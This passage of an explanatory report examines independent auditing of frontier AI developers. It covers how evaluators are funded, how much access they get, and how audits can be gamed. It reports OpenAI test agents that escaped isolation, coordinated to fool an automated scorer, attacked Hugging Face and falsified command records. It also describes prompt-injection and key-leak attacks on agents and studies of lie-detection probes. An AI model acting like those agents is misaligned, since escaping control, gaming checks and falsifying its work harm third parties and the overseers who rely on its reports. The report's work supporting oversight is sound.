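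**Assignment by a third party** directly addresses that fear, and evidence from Gujarat supports it, at least when combined with other measures. The developer can still pay the auditor. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Miles Brundage, who runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), as suggesting a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". But someone has to run the assignment, and there must be enough competent auditors to choose from. A random draw from all of them might send a specialist in hiring tools to a hospital, so whoever runs the assignment would have to keep separate lists by expertise.

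**Pooled or public funding** keeps an auditor's fee from depending on what the auditor finds. It does not give the auditor a reason to work hard, which is presumably why Duflo and colleagues combined a fixed fee with backchecks. Companies that contribute to a pool voluntarily can stop after a bad report, and only a compulsory levy prevents that. Public money can bring political pressure instead, which staff at the US government's testing centre may already have felt.

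Companies can still interview several auditors and hire the one who proposes the gentlest terms. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts to prevent this, and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. They base this body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed companies in the United States.

### Who pays AI evaluators in 2026

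Evaluators of the largest models have no standard way of getting paid. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, generally charges developers the market rate. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out grants from companies it evaluates and pay that depends on the result, and bars staff from evaluating any company in which they have a financial interest. These rules stop a developer from paying for a particular answer, but the developer can still decide not to hire Apollo again.

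AVERI and METR refuse cash from AI developers. Both accept free credits for using the developers' models.

Anthropic has endorsed financial independence for evaluators while also choosing a business partner as one. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. In the same announcement, Anthropic gave METR staff access close to an employee's. A month earlier, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) had named the consulting firm Accenture as another embedded evaluator, and each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

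*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it. Anthropic itself has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Whether the deal meets Anthropic's own criterion depends on whether one considers the whole firm or the team doing the evaluation. Accenture has yearly revenue of around $70 billion and could lose Anthropic as a client without much harm, but the team that writes the findings could not, because its budget comes from evaluating Anthropic. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, which would be hard to reconcile with a strict ban on consulting by auditors.

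### The dispute over METR

METR has gone further than most evaluators to avoid developers' money, yet critics still do not accept it as independent. It is funded by donations from foundations, individuals and pooled funds, along with some government money. It cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it also uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers. Tokens are the fragments of text by which AI companies meter and charge for the use of their models.

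In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Gyges wrote after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The objections differ in kind, and some are stronger than others.

Gyges begins with social ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, some of whom work from the same shared research centre, Constellation. Gyges argues that in accounting, having lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as a conflict of interest, and that METR's staff might have to step aside by that standard. The concern applies even if everyone is honest. Moore and colleagues shifted people's private estimates by giving them a role in a made-up sale, and years of friendship could plausibly shift an auditor's judgement more.

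Gyges points out that tokens are the developers' main product and that the tokens METR receives are worth millions of dollars, while accepting that METR would never resell them. Given its $71 million, METR could presumably buy some of the tokens it uses, so the credits look more like a discount on research costs than a salary. A discount can still create dependence if an evaluator plans its work around it. METR could weaken the objection by publishing the list-price value of its credits and the share of its work that would stop without them.

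The indirect funding is less clear. Coefficient Giving is a large charitable funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The charity funded the research centre from which METR split off. Gyges writes that METR has mostly cut that tie, but it recently received $10 million through a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof. Without proof, these connections show that METR and Anthropic come from the same small community, but they give little evidence of whether a donor has influenced a finding.

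Gyges also points out that METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. This seriously limits what METR can examine, but the limit would apply equally to an evaluator with no ties.

The objection about authority is the most important one, although Gyges ranks it last. A bank's supervisors work for the government and the bank cannot dismiss them, but METR's staff know that Anthropic can end their access at any time.

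METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared internal models and private information. METR wrote that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected the pilot's design and some judgment calls within it. Companies could withdraw silently at any point before they approved the use of their information. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. It stood by its conclusions. Organisations rarely volunteer such evidence against themselves, which is a reason to believe it. The evidence also closely fits the theory that fear of losing a client influences an auditor, since METR took no fee but still needed the companies'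 cooperation.

METR's record is the best evidence against the critics' view. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI speeding up AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, METR objected to the sample size and wording of a staff survey that Anthropic had cited. Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access, so at least one bad review did not end the relationship. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with the disclosure that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

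Anthropic also gave up any power to veto METR's reports, although it can require certain redactions. Those terms came out a month after Gyges' essay and address part of its argument. They protect METR's freedom to publish about work it has already done, but they don't guarantee that Anthropic will invite it to do more. A critical review of a document is also only a mild test of an evaluator's independence, and nobody has yet seen what happens to an evaluator whose finding would delay a major release.

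The rules that evaluators have written for themselves also leave gaps. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, publishes a standard called AEF-1, whose conflict-of-interest checklist includes a question about whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that someone who left the company a month earlier, or who holds a job offer from it, could truthfully answer no. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about the previous 48 months.

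In its disclosures for the October assessment, cited by Bak-Coleman, METR reported that one evaluator had been in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist answer was still "No", so a less scrupulous organization could have followed the form and not mentioned the talks.

Bak-Coleman also found a gap in AEF-1, which forbids a developer to control its evaluator but does not expressly forbid a competitor to do so. Anthropic invested in the interpretability company Goodfire in 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the investment but would let the assessment go ahead. American heart specialists use a stricter rule when they write treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing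 product may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations affected.

In an earlier essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) asks how people would react if oil-company billionaires funded the charities that funded the inspectors of oil companies. Under its own conflict policy, METR considers whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less if a conflict were fully published. METR applies this test to individual staff, but Bak-Coleman wants to apply it to the whole network of donors, charities and former employees, where recusing any one person can't help.

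Working inside the company may add to the problem. The METR team has Anthropic laptops and office space, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues. Maurice Chiodo objected to giving auditors a badge and a desk because they could become friends with the staff. Short and colleagues' finding on repeat visits gives his concern some empirical support. As a compromise, embedded evaluators could gather the evidence, and people who have never worked in the building could write the conclusion.

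METR's reports are probably more credible than those of a firm that the developer pays, because METR has published criticism and disclosed the pressures on its own judgment. That is a reason to rely on what METR reports, but a much weaker reason to assume there was nothing to find when it reports no problems. METR is also not comparable to a bank supervisor while Anthropic decides who gets access.

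### Grading independence

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes three grades for audits, each from 0 to 3. One is for the party that controls the auditor, one for the technology the auditor shares with the audited system, and one for the evidence. Arguments about METR, by contrast, often treat independence as a yes-or-no question. The scheme is meant for audits of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and for the growing number of audits in which an AI agent does some of the auditing.

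| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Who could have altered the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The auditee reviews itself | The audited agent, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | The company that runs the agent, because it controls the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee pays | Only someone who falsified a record before it was sealed |
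| 3 | A body that someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable access | Nobody, provided the secure hardware that produced the record is sound |

Shared technology is a new threat to an auditor's independence. A company might use one AI agent to match invoices and approve payments, and a second to audit the first. If both run on the same family of models, a hidden instruction in an invoice that fools the first will tend to fool the second. The auditing agent could miss the fraud even if it belonged to a completely independent firm. At grade 0 the two systems share a model, and at grade 3 something that does not learn from data, such as a fixed rule or a person, repeats the important checks.

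Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow the mathematics from reliability engineering. If the agent and its auditor each miss a fraction *p* of faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then both miss a given fault with this probability:

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

Suppose the developer and the auditor each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are uncorrelated, 4% of faults get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, 12% do. With a perfect correlation, 20% do, because the auditor catches nothing that the developer missed.

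Hiring more auditors of the same kind helps little if they tend to make the same errors. A group of *n* auditors whose errors have correlation ρ is worth only *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten auditors are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two. Using different brands may help less than buyers expect. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were together worth roughly two independent votes.

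If 18 of the 20 points in that 20% miss rate come from a weakness in the shared model, a hundred auditors from the same family would still let 18% of faults through. Pairing one of them with an auditor that uses different technology and also misses 20% would let through 4%, if the two auditors' misses were unrelated.

That "if" matters because even two systems with nothing in common will fail together on some cases that are hard for both. Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written independently to one specification, and the versions failed together far more often than chance would predict. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that their model leaves out this tendency to fail together, which makes the 4% optimistic.

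Their most striking result relies on the same kind of assumption. They consider an ordinary internal audit of an AI agent that uses a human team, a second agent from the same family and the provider's logs. They calculate that it reveals only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. This assumes that 90% of a same-family auditor's misses have a shared cause and that the internal team reports a fault with probability 0.6. Nobody has measured either number for real audits, so the 5.9% is an illustration. They also find that such an audit catches nothing in half of the fault types, and this finding does not depend on those two numbers.

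The overall grade of an audit is the lowest of its three grades. This rule stops an auditee from advertising an eminent outside firm while controlling all the logs the firm sees. But an audit with grades of 3, 3 and 1 gets the same overall grade as one with 1, 1 and 1, though the former is clearly better, so a relying party should ask for all three. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that an audit of a badly chosen claim would offer only "well-attested irrelevance", even if all three grades were high.

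They do not grade METR, but their scale helps show where the disagreement lies. METR is not on Anthropic's payroll, so it ranks above the usual paid auditor. But it falls short of grade 3 for control because no outside body appointed it and it has no enforceable right to stay. Wherever it relies on ordinary logs that Anthropic keeps, the evidence is grade 1, and the lowest-grade rule makes the audit grade 1 too.

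METR uses free tokens from developers in its evaluations, but who pays for the tokens doesn't affect the grade for shared technology on this scale. If an evaluator has Claude, Anthropic's model, search thousands of Claude's own transcripts for signs of deception, that check gets a 0. The evaluator can raise the grade by repeating the search with another company's model and having people read a random sample of the transcripts that both models marked as harmless.

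## Getting enough access to the model, the records and the staff

Even when auditors are free to report faults, their ability to find them depends heavily on what the developer lets them see. There are three kinds of access, and an audit can combine them.

With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. An auditor of the sepsis model could take a patient's record, add an antibiotic order and see whether the risk score jumps. A jump would show that the model relies on treatment that has already begun, but the auditor can find this only if the developer accepts made-up records and the auditor thinks of trying antibiotics.

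White-box access adds the model's weights and its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The auditor can then calculate which small change to an input would alter the output most, which finds weak points much faster than guessing. They can also fine-tune the model, or train it a little further. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, fine-tuning can reveal whether it has the knowledge to do so.

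Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, such as training data, code, internal test results and staff. With it, auditors could have settled the sepsis question in minutes, because antibiotic orders would appear on the list of inputs.

The current debate began in 2024, when a group of AI researchers argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, although most recent audits of leading systems had relied on it. White-box access allows stronger attacks and closer study of how a model works, and internal documents help an auditor aim tests at likely faults. The researchers also wanted auditors to state what access they had, because a finding of no problems means much less from an auditor who could only query the model. But these general benefits don't settle how much deeper access helps with a particular claim, or what an auditor should accept instead if the developer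 refuses it.

### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this. Their simulated auditor is a probe, a small neural network that they train to do one audit task on models for which they already know the right answer. They varied three resources:

- Access starts with the model's answer alone, then adds the numerical score behind the answer, and then the hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation between input and answer.
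- Data is the number of queries or transcripts the auditor has.
- Compute is the size of the probe, counted in parameters (another word for weights).

They ran each combination 64 times and looked for combinations that performed equally well. Comparing these shows how much of one kind of access makes up for a lack of another, such as how many extra queries would make up for a hidden layer that the developer won't open.

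The first task was to measure fairness. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with five inputs each, and the probe had to estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes, and using a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

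This makes sense because a gap between averages is a fact about outputs, so the main limit is the size of the sample. Suppose an auditor skips the probe and simply averages the model's predictions for *n* people, half from each group. If predictions within each group have a standard deviation of σ, the typical error from chance (the standard error) is:

2σ ÷ √*n*

When σ is 0.4, the standard error is 0.40 for 4 queries, 0.08 for 100 and 0.008 for 10,000. An auditor who wants to compare interview rates should therefore prioritize getting more queries when negotiating access.

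The second task was to catch a developer that cheats by swapping inputs. For example, an auditor might submit one applicant's data to a lending model and get back the model's output for a different applicant. In the experiment, the substitute input was as similar as possible to the real one but produced the opposite output.

Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

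With only yes-or-no answers, the probe scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a bare "yes" contains no information about which applicant it was about. On average, the numerical score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The total is just under 0.70, so even with access to every layer, the average probe would still put about three in ten pairs in the wrong order. Going beyond about 100 queries per model helped little.

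For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four real language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models answered whether statements were true or false, sometimes under instructions to lie, and the probe had to detect the lies. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probes averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, and 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, so thirty times as much data did not quite make up for the missing layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, they reached 0.98.

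Those scores are for the kind of lie the probes were trained on. Goyal and colleagues also tested the probes on other kinds, such as denying knowledge of something because the user has said they want to cause harm. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC was 0.99 on familiar lies and 0.67 on new ones. For one new kind, in which a model picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions, the probes for two of the language models fell to about 0.5. More training data usually made performance on new lies slightly worse, and more access sometimes did too. The probes may have partly learned to recognise when a model has been told to lie, which is of little use when a model lies for another reason. An auditor should therefore ask which kinds of lie a detector has been tested on before relying on its score.

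The small classifiers cannot show the exchange rate for a real lender's model, which may have hundreds of inputs and several components. In the first two tasks, the simulated auditor also practised on more than a thousand similar models with known answers, whereas a real auditor usually has one model and no answer key. Many of the comparisons use the best of the 64 runs, and a real auditor would not know which run was best. But better methods might get more out of the same access, so Goyal and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound.

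The study did not test access to weights, training data, documents or staff, so a developer cannot cite it as a reason to refuse that access. In an earlier experiment that the study mentions, a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered the model's hidden objective, while a team with only black-box access did not.

The broad pattern is more trustworthy than the exact figures, because each result has a plausible explanation that doesn't depend on the model's size. If a developer refuses to give access to the model's internals, an auditor checking for fairness can reasonably accept more queries instead, but an auditor who suspects the developer of swapping answers should not.

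### What embedded evaluators can see

The timing of access also matters. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the breach mainly to an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. An auditor who tested only finished products just before release would not have tested that model.

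Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this argument and adds that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself. It concludes that evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the breach supports it.

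In Anthropic's description, embedded evaluators can watch models take shape in training, follow the decisions about them and speak directly to employees. The company acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what information they should get. The first arrangements differ a good deal:

| Evaluator and developer | People and time | Systems and records | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, since October 2026 | Internal tools and systems, with employee-like access | Risk assessments |
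| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models and saved copies from training, training data, monitoring records, some researchers | Whether models try to subvert their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice |
| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Samples of saved copies, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and how well its monitors work |
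| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026, with staff whom OpenAI approves | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected internal tests, past transcripts, safety documents | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers | Model internals | Monitoring and debugging training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

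METR's team at Anthropic has the broadest access. According to a Japanese report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, the team can use internal tools and systems almost as fully as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. That is a more useful benchmark than "employee-like" access, because employees of a large company do not all have the same access.

OpenAI gives each evaluator narrower access. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but considers the pilot a retreat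 from Altman's promise. OpenAI says the pilot meets its commitments under the White House Accord, which is plausible because the Accord requires much less. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than to an audit because its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers.

Narrow access can be enough for a narrow question. Transluce wants to know whether certain tests catch deception, so it needs the tests, the models and many transcripts, but not OpenAI's plans for its data centres. If it needs something outside the agreement, such as a test that OpenAI did not select, it can ask, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. It can also take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Neither right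 guarantees access, but publishing the refusals gives OpenAI a reason to refuse few requests.

### Six days at OpenAI

The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face breach had much less time. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the inquiry's terms and findings. The three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and had seven agreed questions to answer.

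They still learned that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and that around 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were taking a hacking test, and mistakes in the test made some of their tasks impossible. They set out together to fool the automated scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

The agreement left out earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's investigation and its planned fixes. Goyal and colleagues point out another serious restriction: the researchers could not query the model mainly responsible. They could read what it had done, but could not test whether it would do the same again in a similar situation.

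OpenAI had planned a single visit of two days. According to Ottenheimer (2026), in *METR DFIR Role*, a hostile account of METR's work, the first two visits relied on 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. A sample like that can miss any misconduct that nobody thought to search for. Wijk and colleagues told OpenAI that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back and gave them more, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI deserves some credit for this, and the episode is a good reason for auditors to complain early about incomplete data.

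In roughly 7% of the transcripts that the researchers evaluated, an agent had falsified something by making it look as if it had run a different command from the one it really ran. All the falsification they saw was on a small scale. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in the time available, so the researchers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

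The inquiry is therefore fairly good evidence of what the agents did, but much weaker evidence of how they came to behave that way or whether OpenAI's fixes will work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators would need to run every model involved, see complete transcripts and interview staff, which could take weeks or months. Investigators have little legal leverage to get this access. Goyal and colleagues note that California's law on frontier models did not even require OpenAI to report the breach, because it covers only a narrow class of incidents.

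### Objections to deeper access

Developers worry most about trade secrets. Anthropic says some of its safety information is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training, and some could help malicious actors. These are good reasons not to publish everything, and Anthropic gives them as reasons to show evaluators more than it publishes. Black-box access also carries risks. Goyal and colleagues cite studies in which outsiders used ordinary queries to extract a model's training data or to train cheaper imitations.

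A common compromise is for auditors to work on the developer's premises and devices, as METR does at Anthropic and Transluce will do at OpenAI. This makes leaks less likely, but the developer may be able to see from access logs which files the auditors opened and work out what they suspect. The contract should specify who can read those logs and when.

Developers may also doubt that an auditor can keep their secrets, and two security incidents that METR (2026) disclosed give this doubt some support. In March 2026, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal server behind a login page. A bug silently switched off the login and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker got one of the agents to reveal the key to METR's account with a model developer, and used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks.

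METR was slow to notice partly because its experiments often use huge numbers of tokens. The developer had also supplied the credits for free, so METR had no natural limit on spending and no bill in which to spot the problem. Free credits, which critics treat as a threat to METR's independence, also weakened its security in this case.

In May, METR accidentally exposed a way to query a database of its evaluation results. The database was meant to hold only data from non-sensitive models, but it also held some sensitive data. An outside security researcher found and reported the flaw. Attackers targeting METR around the same time had probed the same entry point, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw.

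METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. It has since hired a security lead, separated its public systems from its internal ones and started to monitor for unusual use of its keys. But METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) appeared a month before the first incident and already described managed computers, logging and limits on what each researcher could see. Those controls did not stop someone from putting a key on a personal server. Developers can fairly ask for evidence that an auditor's staff follow its security policy, since auditors ask developers for the same thing. Still, the incidents are a stronger reason to keep sensitive material on the developer's machines than to exclude auditors.

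Another objection is that access alone proves nothing. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make the results useful now that leading companies have promised to let evaluators in. An announcement that six evaluators have company laptops does not show whether the model is safe. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

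The evidence supports this objection. Some of Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors got worse at recognising new lies when given access to more of the model. In its October assessment at Anthropic, METR had some of the deepest access any outside evaluator has had, and still found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anyone relying on an audit should ask which tests the auditor ran with their access and what result would have changed their mind. Limited access is still unacceptable, because even an expert could not have detected swapped answers from a list of yeses and noes.

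### Staff who are free to talk

Staff may know things that nobody chose to write down. An engineer may know, for example, that the team dropped a test after a bad result, or that the alerts improved suspiciously fast after antibiotic orders became an input in March. An auditor who hears this can immediately ask for the right file, which they might otherwise never learn exists.

Employees will not say such things if they fear for their jobs. A company must be able to punish real leaks, and an employee can share too much even with an approved evaluator. But an employee who isn't sure which conversations the company allows has good reason to say as little as possible.

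The simplest remedy is for the developer to state in writing, before the first interview, which subjects staff may discuss, and to promise not to punish anyone who keeps to them. The auditor should choose whom to interview and see them without a manager or company lawyer in the room. Former employees are also worth interviewing, though some will have a grievance.

Under the terms of OpenAI's new pilots, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule has some merit, because an employee may be mistaken, and an attestation makes the company answerable for the statement. But it works least well when nobody has written a fact down and the company would rather not confirm it, which is when the auditor most needs an interview. Apollo can at least report that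 OpenAI declined to attest.

### What to ask for

An auditor can use the claim being tested to decide what to request. Asking for everything is likely to lead to a long negotiation and may produce more documents than the auditor can read.

| Claim | What to request | Why less is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The hiring tool selects groups at similar rates | Outputs for all real applicants, their group where known, and a large allowance of queries | A small sample can make a fair tool look unfair, or the reverse |
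| The sepsis model gives early warning | The list of inputs, and the times of alerts, treatment orders and diagnoses | Late alerts look the same as early ones |
| The answers the auditor received came from the model | Numerical scores and hidden layers, or permission to run the model independently | Yes-or-no answers cannot reveal a swap |
| The model does not lie to users | At least one hidden layer, the raw reasoning where there is any, and examples of several kinds of lie | A detector may recognise only the kind on which it trained |
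| The model cannot help someone make a weapon | A version without safeguards, and permission to fine-tune it | A refusal can hide an ability |
| The company follows its safety policy | Logs, internal test results, and interviews with staff whom the auditor picks | A written policy is no evidence of what people do |
| The company has fixed the cause of an incident | Every model involved, complete transcripts, saved copies from training, and staff who worked on it | Transcripts alone show what happened but may not show why |

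Some signs that access is too thin are visible before any results arrive:

- The developer picks the transcripts or test cases, and the auditor cannot draw a random sample from the full set.
- The auditor cannot run the model that the claim is about, only a similar one.
- The contract fixes the number of days before anyone knows how much material there is.
- A manager sits in on every interview, or staff keep referring the auditor back to the press office.
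- The auditor has no right to report which requests the developer refused. A reader then cannot tell an auditor who looked and found nothing from one who was not allowed to look.

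## Checking that the model tested is the model in use

An auditor can test the right claim with good access and correct measurements, and still describe a model that no customer uses. The developer may supply a special version for the audit, update the model afterwards, or recognise the auditor's requests and answer them differently.

### Accurate results about the wrong version

American regulators test a car's emissions on rollers in a laboratory. Volkswagen put software in its diesel cars that detected such a test, partly by checking whether the wheels turned while the steering wheel stayed still, and switched the emission controls fully on. In normal driving the software cut the controls back, and the cars gave off up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory's figures were therefore accurate for the test but not for the road. Researchers at West Virginia University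 found the difference by driving cars fitted with measuring equipment on ordinary roads, and published their figures in 2014. The following year Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

In April 2025, Meta announced that its new language model, Llama 4 Maverick, had reached second place on LMArena's public leaderboard, where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, but released the weights of a different version to the public. Meta had mentioned this in small print, but LMArena said it should have been made clearer, and LMArena changed its rules. When LMArena added the public version to the leaderboard, it came 32nd.

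An update can also make a result out of date, even if nobody means to deceive. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice. It also describes a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators searched for in its Ad Library, a search tool that helps regulators find fraudulent advertisements. Meta repeatedly ran the same searches itself and deleted the advertisements it found, so the regulators' searches gave a much better impression of the platform than it deserved.

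### A model that is fair only on the audited inputs

Aïvodji and colleagues introduced the term "fairwashing" in 2019 to describe a company explaining a biased model's decisions with a simple set of rules that looks fair and matches most of those decisions. Researchers now also use the word for a model that appears fair only during audits, as in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023).

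Yan and Zhang formalized this second problem in *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022). They assume the company may replace its model after the audit with any other that gives the same answers to the auditor's queries. It cannot change those answers, because the auditor could repeat the queries and notice. An audit is manipulation-proof if its estimate stays within a chosen margin of the true value whichever replacement the company picks.

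Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that clever queries cannot achieve this for very flexible models. Their result makes these assumptions:

- The model answers yes or no, and the auditor measures the gap between two groups' rates of "yes".
- The list of possible inputs is finite, and both sides know which group each input belongs to.
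- The company can choose from a family of models that contains one for every possible pattern of answers.

Under these assumptions, no method of choosing a fixed number of queries gives a better guarantee than choosing them at random, even if the auditor chooses each query based on earlier answers.

Suppose there are 5,000 male and 5,000 female applicants, and the auditor tests the model on 100 of each. The model accepts 50 men and 50 women, so the measured gap in acceptance rates is zero. The company then switches to a model that gives the same answers for those 200 applicants but accepts all the remaining men and rejects all the remaining women. It now accepts 99% of men and 1% of women, and an auditor who repeats the 200 queries sees no change. Picking a different 200 applicants would not have helped, because the model's answers for them would not limit its answers for the other 9,800.

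No employer would want that replacement, and a simple model could not behave that way. A score that adds up five numbers cannot memorise 200 exceptions, so each of its answers gives some information about the others. Large modern models come much closer to fitting any pattern, and experiments confirmed that models with more capacity are harder to audit robustly. But the theorem covers an auditor who can only repeat old queries. An auditor who returns with 200 new, randomly chosen applicants would notice a large change immediately, so there is good reason to plan a second visit.

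### Changing a few answers during the audit

A developer that recognises the auditor's queries does not have to replace its model at all, because it can alter a few answers as it sends them. Suppose the true gap is *d*, the criterion allows a gap of *ε*, and the smaller group has *n* people in the audit. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues showed that the developer must change at least this many answers to pass, rounded up:

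(*d* − *ε*) × *n*

With 200 people in each group, a developer can hide an excess of 0.01 by changing two answers. Chance variation would make an excess that small hard to detect even in 400 unaltered answers. An excess of 0.10 is more worrying, and hiding it takes only 20 changes.

One defence is to plant canaries, which are queries whose honest answer the auditor already knows, perhaps from an ordinary customer account. If the developer changes *m* of *N* answers, and each of *k* canaries has a probability *q* of looking like any other query, the chance that at least one canary reveals the change is:

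1 − (1 − *qm* ÷ *N*)<sup>*k*</sup>

For 20 changes among 400 answers, five canaries and a *q* of 0.8, this is only 18%.

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues therefore propose hiding the audit inside a larger set of queries. The developer answers, for example, 2,000 agreed queries and locks in the answers. The auditor then looks up 400 of them by private information retrieval, an encrypted search that hides from the developer which entries the auditor reads. By their formula, about 310 changes would give a developer with an excess of 0.10 at least a 95% chance of passing, and five canaries would catch that many changes 48% of the time. That many changes are sufficient but not necessary, so a developer willing to accept more risk of failing could make fewer. Calculations for three real datasets often showed about double the usual chance of detection, but the chance stayed very low, even with 50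 canaries, where the smallest group made up only 8% of the data.

The encryption is fast, with lookups taking from about a thousandth of a second to a few seconds. But the developer still knows an audit is under way, so it could answer all 2,000 queries with a special model. The auditor therefore needs some evidence of which model customers get.

### Unannounced queries and statistical comparison

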